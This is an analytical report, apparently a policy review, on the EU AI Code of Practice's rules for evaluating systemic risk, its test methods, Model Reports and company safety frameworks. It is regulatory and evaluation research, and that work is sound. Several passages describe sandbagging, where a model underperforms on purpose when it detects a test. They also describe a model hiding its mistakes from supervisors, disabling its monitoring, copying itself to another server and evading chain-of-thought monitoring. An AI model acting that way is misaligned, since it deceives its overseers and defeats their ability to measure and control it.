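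Appendix 2 of the safety chapter sets the conditions for the exemption, and its definition of a reference model is the main obstacle to this plan. Unless it was on the market before July 2025, a reference model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. Model A qualifies by its date, but Model B is too recent and would need to have completed the full assessment. Elsewhere, the appendix refers to the "exempted" parts of that assessment, which implies that a model that used the exemption has not completed it. If so, the company must compare every new model with A or another model that completed the full assessment. It might be able to claim the exemption for C, with a score of 44, but it could hardly call the difference between 40 and 58 minor.

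A company's lawyers could argue that B can still serve as a reference, because the chapter requires outside evaluation "unless" a model is similarly safe, so B completed everything the assessment required. Appendix 2 also doesn't explicitly say that an exempted model can't become a reference. The stricter reading fits the wording better, but the AI Office could remove the doubt with one sentence of guidance.

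Other conditions would slow the chain down even on the lenient reading:

- The new model must also score no higher on general capabilities, apart from minor gains. A company that advertises its new flagship as a great improvement will struggle to claim this.
- The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. An old test on which every model scores close to 100 would hide any growth in ability, so it should not qualify.
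- The company must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.
- If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another reference or carry out the work it skipped. The newer model can stay on sale in the meantime, and may be obsolete before the deadline.

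Defenders can also say that qualified evaluators are scarce and would waste their time testing every cheaper or slightly adjusted version of a model they already know. That seems right, and the exemption will probably be most useful for such variants and of little use for a company's most capable models. The danger is greatest when a company improves a model slightly every few weeks and no single version looks new.

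### Too weak, or too heavy?

Critics of the Code want opposite things. Some think it demands too little. Although Muller took part in one of the drafting groups as an expert, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin fault the Code for relying heavily on what companies were already doing. They point out that individual models don't need approval before release, and that the Code neglects the risks of models that companies use only internally. They still call it "a broadly positive step forward".

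Gardhouse and colleagues, two of whom work at The Future Society, are more concerned about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Code names loss of control as a risk but, they write, "offers little concrete guidance on mitigation". For instance, it doesn't discuss emergency stops or procedures for overseeing an agent. They add that a model's developer can't foresee every risk that arises once another company connects the model to its own tools. A Model Report might then describe careful tests of something quite different from what people use.

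The Code addresses part of this by requiring evaluations to match the tools and software with which the company expects people to use the model. A material change in that use can also require an updated report. The complaint about emergency stops still holds, but it concerns mitigation more than evaluation, since a company could measure loss of control well and still have little idea what to do about it.

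Some scholars go further and doubt that anyone can evaluate systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that earlier writers used "risk theatre" to describe duties that look strict but leave it uncertain which risks count. Hacker and colleagues themselves object that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and so overlooks harms that come from many systems interacting or from ordinary models that make the same mistake everywhere. A company could do excellent research on the risks the Code lists and learn nothing about these harms.

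Kyrychenko and colleagues found "insufficient operational guidance" on risk assessment despite detailed rules about its structure. Their finding concerns AI regulation in many countries, so it is only indirect evidence about the Code. One would expect to see this gap before compliance theater develops, because a company can fill in a report's required headings without knowing how to assess the risks.

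Some companies complain instead that the Code demands too much. In a LinkedIn post in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign. He said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back advanced AI in Europe. Earlier that month, the EU AI Champions Initiative, an industry group, had published a letter from more than 40 European companies asking for a two-year pause before important parts of the Act took effect. One of them, Mistral AI, later signed the Code. xAI accepted the safety chapter but complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation.

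These objections are mostly about cost and legal overreach. An expensive test can still teach people a great deal, so the objections support the charge of theater only if the extra work produces no extra safety, which Kaplan didn't try to show in his post. The companies have a point about scarce staff, since the people who can write a good Model Report are probably the ones who could design better tests. Defenders reply that much of the burden comes from the Act, which binds Meta anyway. The Code also lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate and small firms give less detail in their reports.

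The remedies also conflict. Fixed limits and compulsory safeguards would satisfy many in the first group but make the Code even less acceptable to Meta. Shorter reports would please the companies but leave outsiders with less to check.

### Where the two positions part

Most of this dispute is about how people will behave under the rules, so reading the text more closely won't settle it. Defenders and critics make different predictions on five points.

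- **New methods.** Defenders expect the "state of the art" standard to make companies invent or adopt better tests. Critics expect the old tests with longer write-ups. A method that appeared after July 2025, and that a company would not have paid for otherwise, would count for the defenders.
- **Usable documents.** A researcher should be able to find a mistake in a company's reasoning from what it discloses. If the published summaries leave out too much for that, only the AI Office can learn from the full reports.
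- **Outside access.** Independent evaluators need enough time and access to contradict a company before it releases a model. Critics expect companies to rely on the exceptions, or to invite evaluators too late to matter.
- **Honest incident reports.** The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Defenders hope this will encourage candor. The best evidence would be reports of embarrassing failures that nobody outside the company had noticed.
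- **A regulator able to check.** Almost every reply to the critics assumes that somebody at the AI Office will question a weak risk tier, reject a doubtful exemption or repeat a test. If nobody does, a company can do well on paper whatever the quality of its experiments.

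## Whether the duty to evaluate has produced new test methods

The Code describes a good test in some detail, so a company that wants to improve its tests can start there. Measure 3.2 requires Signatories to use evaluation methods that suit the model and the risk, and gives eight examples. Some are familiar, such as question sets and benchmarks, and others are closer to research. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model, and model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Appendix 3 sets the quality standard for these evaluations.

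### The quality standard

In Appendix 3, Samwald and colleagues divide scientific rigor into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, and add a separate requirement on elicitation.

*Internal validity* means that a result is accurate for the test as the company ran it. Suppose a model has the chance to sabotage software in 20 tasks and never does. A model that sabotages one task in seven would still get this result about 5 percent of the time, so 20 tasks are too few to be reassuring. This is why the Code's glossary mentions sample size and statistical power. It also mentions keeping test questions out of the training data and repeating the test under different conditions.

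*External validity* means that a test result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A model might refuse to wipe a database when a tester asks in a chat window, but wipe one during a six-hour job with access to a company's servers. The chat test would then be accurate but cover the wrong situation. A Signatory can guard against this by documenting how the test differs from real use and by varying the test environment.

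*Reproducibility* means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Suppose one team reports that a model solves 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks and a second team gets 35 percent. The first team let the model retry after errors but didn't report this, so nobody can explain the gap.

*Elicitation* has to bring out as much of a model's capability as a likely attacker or user could, so testers can give the model more computing time, better software or extra training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published practice with this part of the appendix. It records practices such as flexible limits on how much text a model can produce in hacking tests, and "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

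Elicitation must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers. The glossary's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when the model detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model correctly answers 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry. The testers train it on the correct answers to half of the questions, and its score on the other half rises from 20 to 42 out of 50. Fifty examples can hardly teach that much chemistry, so the model could probably already answer those questions and was deliberately underperforming.

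This technique doesn't work well for propensities, because training a model to behave badly changes the tendency testers want to measure. Enough pressure will probably make a model misbehave, but without any, a model that recognizes the test can behave well. The appendix requires companies to elicit propensities as well as capabilities, but doesn't say how much pressure is fair.

Evaluation teams must also get adequate resources, including, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The engineering budget must cover a search for software bugs and refusals that lower a score, since a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. All of this is good scientific practice, and the Code made it a commitment, but researchers had worked out most of it before July 2025.

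### How much testing is enough

EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so the AI Office can't routinely demand the most expensive test of every risk. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this principle into a method for choosing tests. The journal Science published the paper in February, after the AI Office held a series of workshops with outside evaluators. Nine of the 22 authors worked at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, though all wrote in a personal capacity.

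Under the principle, an evaluation must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if the regulator can learn enough about the risk from it. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the evaluation is realistic, specific to the risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect a change in the model. A benchmark on which every model scores 99 percent isn't sensitive enough. An evaluation is necessary if no less burdensome one is at least as effective. Burden includes money, computing power and staff time, but also intrusiveness, such as having to interrupt a service. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what the regulator learns from it, given the company's size and the latest estimate of the model's risk.

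One can plot each possible evaluation as a point on a graph of effectiveness against burden. A single benchmark gives many points, because a company can run it on 20 tasks or 2,000, with simple or elaborate tools. Suppose test A has an effectiveness of 40 and costs €10,000, test B also has 40 but costs €30,000, and test C has 70 and costs €100,000. Test B is unnecessary because A is just as effective and costs less. A and C lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, because no cheaper test matches either of them. If the regulator needs an effectiveness of at least 50, only C is suitable. If 30 is enough, the regulator has to weigh C's extra information against its extra cost.

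In practice, nobody has such numbers. Mougan and colleagues accept that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, and they leave measuring effectiveness to future research.

Their worked case asks whether a criminal could use a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing benchmarks and suggest that a regulator might require the cheapest one first and move to the others if the risk looks higher. With invented scores, the procedure could run like this:

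1. *HonestCyberEval* shows the model pieces of code that contain planted flaws. It is cheap to set up and run. If the model fails all 40 tasks even with this much help, it is unlikely to succeed against a real system, and testing can stop. If it solves 30, the result says little about real attacks, because nobody tells a real attacker where to look.
2. *BountyBench* comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. The company has to set up several systems to run it. The model finds flaws in 12 of 25 systems but exploits only 3, so the testers now know where it struggles. Better tools might solve that problem, so they continue.
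3. *CyberGym* tests the whole attack on a larger and more varied set of flaws, and appears to cost the most. The model succeeds on 30 of 200 tasks, or 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. With 3 successes in 20 tasks, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 36 percent.

In the case study, nobody ran a model through the three stages or measured the resources each one requires. Co-author Vasilios Mavroudis also helped create HonestCyberEval. All three benchmarks are older than the Code, so only the way of choosing between them is new. That could still be useful, because Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document how effective and burdensome their evaluations are, which would let others compare them.

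A better test affects companies only once it counts as state of the art, and neither the Act nor the Code specifies who decides this. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes letting the whole community of experts help advance the standard. Anyone could send the AI Office a new method with evidence such as peer review or an independent reproduction. The AI Office would check that the method is proportionate and feasible for companies to use, and that outsiders can verify the claims made for it. The memo also recommends a public register of current methods, with restricted access to sensitive details. The proposal is sensible, but it had not been adopted as of May 2026, ten months after the Code was published.

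### Tests that the Commission is paying for

The AI Office is also buying new tests directly. The contracts are worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Office Tender*, and come in six lots. Five cover particular risks, and the sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and which thresholds should cause concern. They build new evaluation tools, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new developments and run complex studies on request.

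Several winners have announced their roles. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (Technopolis Group, 2026) covers the lot on sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. *‘You should freak out’* (The Irish Times, 2026) names three contractors for the lot on loss of control, citing EU procurement records.

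| Lot | Subject | Contractors named in these reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, but no lead |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
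| 6 | Software for testing agents | None |

An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years. That would pay for a small team, but not for many large experiments on frontier models.

The announcements date from February and March 2026 and mostly list plans. SecureBio (2026), a group that assesses biological threats, will use its existing Virology Capabilities Test, develop new tests where coverage is poor, and measure how well human experts do on them. The expert scores matter because a model's score of 40 percent on a virology exam is hard to interpret without knowing whether virologists score 20 or 90 percent. No new test from any of the six lots seems to have been made public by December 2026, but this is only weak evidence of failure because the contracts still have two years to run.

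Some of the new tools may never become public, because the tender notice specifies evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and prevents companies from training their models to pass. But outside researchers can't find mistakes in, or build on, a test they have never seen. The AI Office could partly address this by publishing the method with some sample tasks, letting vetted researchers inspect the rest, and releasing old tasks when it replaces them.

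The EU is also funding more academic work. Ideal-ist, a network that helps researchers apply for EU grants, reproduces a call under the Horizon research program for new methods of evaluating general-purpose models. One of the call's aims is to support the AI Office's own evaluations. The call is good evidence of demand for new methods, but it doesn't show that any have been developed yet.

### What independent researchers found

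A month after the Code appeared, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far popular benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. It started with the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using, left out pure coding and math tests, and added one newer exam, which gave six benchmarks with 194,955 questions.

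Human experts labeled a sample of 597 questions with the Code's categories. Prandi and colleagues then tried three language models on the same sample, picked the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it label everything. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 means perfect agreement. These were some of the counts:

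| Source of risk listed in the Code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking or harmful resistance to changed goals | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
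| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues counted 844 questions, or 0.4 percent, as relevant to loss of control. Even this count is generous, because all but 31 of them are misalignment questions, most of which come from philosophy exams and ask about ethical theories. A model can answer such questions correctly and still disable its monitoring.

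The large numbers are no more reliable than the small ones. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and they count as such only because a wrong answer to a factual question is technically a false statement.

The study shows that a company can't meet the Code's standard with popular benchmarks alone. But it left out most specialized tests, so it can't show that companies lack better ones. For example, its review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, which were not among the six it included.

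*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which compares 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks that concern the Code's four main risks. The model first answers the original version of each item, which doesn't count toward the final score because the model may have memorized it. It then gets altered versions, which change the wording, tone or framing, or ask it to reconsider its answer. Finally, another language model writes a realistic work setting around the request, with background documents and some pressure to complete the task.

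Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer behavior. Emmerson and colleagues calculate an average over the altered versions and a worst case, which counts only the model's least safe answer to each item. Worst-case scores were 14.8 to 36.6 points lower than the averages. The choice of measure can also change how models compare. Qwen 3.7 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly equal averages of 72.3 and 72.4, but their worst-case scores were 49.3 and 35.8.

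Part of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect. Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90 percent of the time, at random, whatever the wording. Over five versions of each question, its average score is 90 percent, but it answers all five safely for only 59 percent of questions. Its worst-case score is therefore 31 points below its average, so a gap between the two doesn't prove that the model is sensitive to wording. The worst-case score is still the better guide to misuse, because an attacker can try five wordings and needs only one to work.

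Emmerson and colleagues checked their method more carefully than many leaderboards do. Two language models graded the answers that fixed rules couldn't score, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A person who compared 96 altered items with the originals found that 83 percent still tested the same harm, although only 67 percent of the manipulation items did. The dashboard may still mislead people. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

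The code and data are public, so other researchers can change the benchmarks or add new ones. The index may also reach the regulator through Zhijing Jin, a co-author who sits on the Scientific Panel, whose tasks include advising on evaluation methods, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Two models from Mistral AI, which signed the whole Code, had the two lowest worst-case scores, below both of Meta's models. These scores don't show a breach, and the two models may not be in the systemic-risk class. But the AI Office could use a result like this to ask a company whether its own tests found the same thing.

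*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for judging the evaluations themselves. Under one rule, a benchmark is void if its measure of contamination (overlap with the training data) reaches 0.40. Under another, a system that takes unsafe actions at a rate of 20 percent or more gets the lowest safety rating, however well it does elsewhere. These rules would stop a good average from hiding a serious failure. But they rely mostly on existing benchmarks, and Raza and colleagues have yet to validate the framework in practice.

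### How the work does on the five tests

The new work is mostly in how researchers choose, combine and rework tests. The tiered procedure and the EuroSafeAI pipeline are new, but most of their tasks come from older benchmarks. The two benchmark studies offer some evidence of validity, because both teams compared their automated judges with people, but the tiered procedure has no such evidence yet.

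Outsiders can use the published papers and the EuroSafeAI code, but may never see the tools that the Commission is buying. None of the published studies reports that a company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the study's results, though a company could have done so privately.

The case that the regime caused this work is fairly strong. The AI Office organized the workshops behind the Science paper and is paying for the six lots, and both benchmark studies take their categories from the Code. Some of the work would probably have happened anyway. SecureBio, for instance, already had a contract for biological evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

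Defenders of the Code mainly expected the companies to develop better tests, but the new methods described here come from the regulator, its contractors and academics. These methods show that the Code can organize research outside the companies. Judging whether it also improves the companies' own experiments requires looking at what they have done and disclosed.

### Loss of control and misalignment

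Alignment researchers have the most to gain from tests of loss of control, the area where public results are thinnest. *Bench-2-CoP* shows how little the popular benchmarks cover loss of control, but it contains no new test. The contracts with METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI could produce new tests. The Irish Times reported that the contractors would build tools to help officials judge how the risk changes over time.

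The EuroSafeAI index includes loss of control, but the evidence that it is valid for this risk is weak. Human graders checked only five responses in this category, too few to tell whether the automated judges are reliable. The work settings are also built around a request to the model, which suits misuse, where the danger is that the model complies. For loss of control, researchers also need to know what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, such as whether it copies itself to another server to finish a task.

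Some models also behaved better in the realistic settings than on the original questions. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 85.8 to 90.7, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 to 51.5. Claude may have understood the situation better with more context, or it may have recognized an artificial scenario and been more careful. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and anyone predicting how the model behaves in real use would need to know.

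Sandbagging also undermines the tiered procedure. Starting with a cheap test makes sense if a model that fails it can't do the task. But a model that recognizes the test and fails on purpose would never reach the harder stages, even though it needs them most. Mougan and colleagues say the failure must be convincing and unambiguous, but they don't discuss deliberate failure. For loss of control, testers should probably check that the model is trying before they accept a low score, for example with the extra training described earlier, although this would make the first stage more expensive.

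Whether to keep tests secret is also harder to decide for this risk. Publishing a test of sabotage doesn't help anyone build a weapon, but future models may learn from it what such tests look like. On the other hand, alignment researchers often learn more from reading exactly what a model did and in what situation than from its score. If the Commission keeps both the tasks and the transcripts private, its officials may make better decisions, but researchers will learn very little.

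The contractors' work on thresholds could affect companies sooner than any new test. Officials could compare even an unofficial figure from the AI Office with the limits that Signatories set for themselves. For loss of control, a useful threshold would cover both what a model can do and how often it does it unprompted. One model might disable its monitoring in 90 percent of attempts when told to, but never do so unprompted in 10,000 ordinary tasks. It would need different safeguards from a model that succeeds only 30 percent of the time but tries unprompted once in every 200 tasks.

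## What developers now document and who can read it

Companies' own experiments are harder to judge than the work of academics or the AI Office's contractors, because most of the record is confidential and goes only to the AI Office. The Code requires Signatories to document nearly everything an alignment researcher would want to know about a test, so the regime could produce good science that outside scientists cannot read.

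### Four documents and their readers

A Signatory with a systemic-risk model produces four main documents.

| Document | Contents | Readers | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | The model's architecture, size, inputs and outputs, license, training process and data, computing power and energy use | The AI Office and national authorities on request; companies that build on the model see some of the fields | The public sees it only if the company chooses to publish it |
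| Framework | Risk tiers, the safeguards each tier calls for, forecasts of when models will reach the next tier, and who is responsible for what | The AI Office, within five business days of the company approving it | Complete and unredacted, but officials must keep it confidential |
| Model Report | One model's risks, evaluations and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | The AI Office, normally by release day | Redactions only where national security law requires them; officials must keep it confidential |
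| Public summary | High-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards | Anyone | The company removes sensitive material first |

The Model Documentation Form is the least useful of the four for alignment research because it has no section on dangerous abilities or behavior. According to the Transparency chapter in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the form covers the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from all providers. For systemic-risk models, the safety chapter requires separate, detailed records of evaluations and safeguards, which the AI Office can request.

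Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. As a result, the AI Office can't simply pass a Model Report to a university that wants to check it, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes.

The duty to publish is weak. Under Measure 10.2 of the safety chapter, a Signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The company makes the first judgment about what is necessary. It could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full report. Under the same wording, a researcher could answer that publication is necessary, because outsiders find mistakes officials miss and a business using the model can't manage a risk it doesn't know about.

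A company that does publish can also leave out sensitive material. A statement such as "The model stayed below our loss-of-control tier, and we monitor its use" might count as a high-level description.

### What a Model Report contains

The full report is much richer. In the chapter's text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it includes:

- all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring method and, where they exist, human scores for comparison
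- how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and how large each risk is with the safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
- the five or more random samples from each evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects how one understands a risk
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the conditions that would undermine it
- the limitations of the safeguards, for example that training a model on examples of bad behavior can make later bad behavior harder to spot
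- how people have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they are likely to
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The report must also contain a model specification, which describes how the company intends the model to behave. It states the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse to help. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* points out that this formalizes something OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

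Another item covers changes that affect how well safeguards work. The chapter's example is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read. Developers often monitor models by reading this text, so they are likely to be the first to notice the change. But the chapter lists this change only as an example of relevant information, so a developer might leave it out unless the AI Office asks.

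Suppose a Signatory gives a model 300 programming jobs to check whether it hides its mistakes from a supervisor, and it does so in 9 of them (3 percent). The public summary states that concealment was rare and within the company's limits. The full report adds that all nine jobs had a tight deadline, and that in four of them the model's reasoning mentioned that nobody was likely to check. A researcher would want to test the effect of deadlines, but could learn about them only from the full report.

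The random samples would probably not reveal the problem, because five transcripts picked at random from the 300 would include none of the nine about 86 percent of the time. The AI Office would need about 85 transcripts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the nine. It can ask for more than five, but the duty to include especially informative transcripts probably matters more here. That duty depends on the company recognizing such transcripts and being honest.

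### System cards

The public usually learns about evaluations from system cards, also called model cards, which developers publish when they release a model. System cards are older than the Code, and OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had published them with major releases for years. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, described below, the company treats the card as separate from the Model Report and promises to publish "details" of its assessments in the card or in other launch reports.

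Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model family, covering test results, known limitations and some information about training. It also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, which explain the threats it considered, its safeguards and its decisions on whether to continue development and deployment. Together these documents contain much of the same information as a Model Report. But companies usually choose which transcripts to print in a system card, so readers can't treat those transcripts as a random sample.

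Most public documentation is less detailed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that over 90 percent included the technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Among recent cards from five leading developers, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, with tests by several outside groups and evaluations of deception. Meta's card for Llama 4 gave more prominence to subjects such as the model's environmental footprint. The percentages measure only whether a topic appears, so a card with one vague sentence on safety could count the same as one with fifty pages of results.

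### A public Framework compared with the Code

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good example of what a leading developer discloses. OpenAI published it in May 2026 both as the public summary of its Framework under the Code and to meet California's requirement that large developers publish a framework. Measure 1.1 of the Code's safety chapter lists what a full Framework must contain, and the public summary covers some items on that list more fully than others.

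| Required in the full Framework | What OpenAI published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When lighter evaluations take place between full assessments, and why | Two possible triggers, an updated model or a suspected change in risk, without a justification | Partial |
| Risk tiers and criteria for accepting risks | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation | Partial |
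| Safeguards needed at each tier | General types of safeguards, not matched to tiers | Absent |
| When a model is likely to exceed the highest tier reached so far | No estimate | Absent |
| How outside input affects decisions | A list of experts the company "may" consult | Partial |
| Who is responsible for systemic risk | The board of OpenAI Ireland has oversight; an older document has more detail | Partial |
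| How the company updates the Framework | Who proposes and reviews changes, a yearly assessment, and a public log of material changes | Present |

The gaps don't prove a breach, because this is a summary and the AI Office receives the full version. OpenAI also writes that its older Preparedness Framework describes part of its practice. Still, the summary best covers the procedure for updating the document and omits the two items that would most help outsiders predict what the company will do.

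The loss-of-control tiers are the most interesting part for alignment researchers. A model in the first tier can deceive people only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily. In the second, it can reliably evade a variety of evaluations, including monitoring of its chain of thought, and can hide software flaws that survive an expert's review. In the third, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. Researchers could build tests for these descriptions, but OpenAI calls most of the descriptions exploratory and gives no scores that would place a model in a tier. The document also doesn't specify which tiers OpenAI's current models have reached.

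Harmful manipulation has no tiers, although the Code requires them for this risk too. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for influence campaigns, since their effect depends on who spreads the messages and how many people see them. But it doesn't meet the Code's requirement for tiers, and the AI Office could fairly ask what OpenAI's full Framework contains on manipulation.

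The document also describes a sensible approach to uncertainty. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may appear later. It reports treating some models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out.

### Frameworks before and after the Code

Finding out what the Code changed requires knowing what companies wrote before it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' Frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company earned 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

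Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. A Framework that combined the companies' best answers to each criterion would have scored 54, so companies could have written much better Frameworks without any new ideas. The scores measure written promises, not whether companies keep them. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, whose founder, Campos, is a co-author and has publicly defended the Code. SaferAI also helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write the Framework that came third.

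The results are most useful as a baseline, because several of the Frameworks were published before the Code or only shortly after it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' Frameworks with the Code's measures. It dates OpenAI's version to April 2025, Anthropic's to May and Meta's to 14 July, four days after the Code appeared.

Campos expected the Code to bring the largest gains in risk modeling and risk estimation, and both had room to improve. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios of how harm could occur. None of the twelve companies published the probability or severity of the risks it had modeled, or committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. OpenAI's newer document is a small step forward because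 the company now reports making estimates for three risks, but it does not publish them.

The clearest change since July 2025 is that more companies cover harmful manipulation. Google added it to its Framework in September 2025, Anthropic included it in a new Frontier Compliance Framework in December, and OpenAI followed in May 2026. The Code is a better explanation for this change than California's law, which took effect in January 2026 and doesn't list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. OpenAI's definitions of cyber offence and weapons risks also repeat the Code's wording almost exactly. The Code's influence on Google is less certain, because Google may have acted on its own research. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which shows that a company can add a risk to its framework before it has a method for assessing it.

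Anthropic and OpenAI now each maintain two documents, one for legal compliance and one for their own policy. Anthropic describes its compliance document as its framework for California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as its own policy, and its legal department oversees updates to the compliance document. This arrangement probably resembles what Edelman saw in her study of employers.

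But the compliance documents go beyond the companies' voluntary policies. Anthropic's covers cyber offence and manipulation, neither of which has a threshold in its voluntary policy. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it wrote that the required Frameworks would build on its own policy. For such a company, the Code mostly makes an existing practice mandatory, which is valuable if the company later wants to drop it.

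Some companies weakened their promises during this period, and xAI is the strongest example of a Signatory moving away from the Code's requirements. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft Framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI had signed the safety chapter, which requires measurable risk tiers, but the AI Office couldn't yet enforce it.

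The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. The three that signed the Code could do this without breaching it, because Signatories set their own limits.

No company clearly wrote its first Framework because of the Code. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. That timing may instead reflect the 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish Frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. All twelve of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had made that promise.

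Mistral AI would be the best candidate for a developer that wrote a Framework because of the Code. It made the same promise in Seoul and later signed the Code, but by June 2026 it hadn't published a Framework. If it has a model in the systemic-risk class, it must give one to the AI Office, and the Code may have caused it to write one, though only the AI Office would know.

### Signatories compared with Meta and Chinese developers

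The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and an optional company survey. The table compares the July 2026 grades with those from the previous winter and with the earlier Framework scores.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks, July 2026 |
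|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | No | 21% | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | No | None published | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None published | D- | D- | D- |
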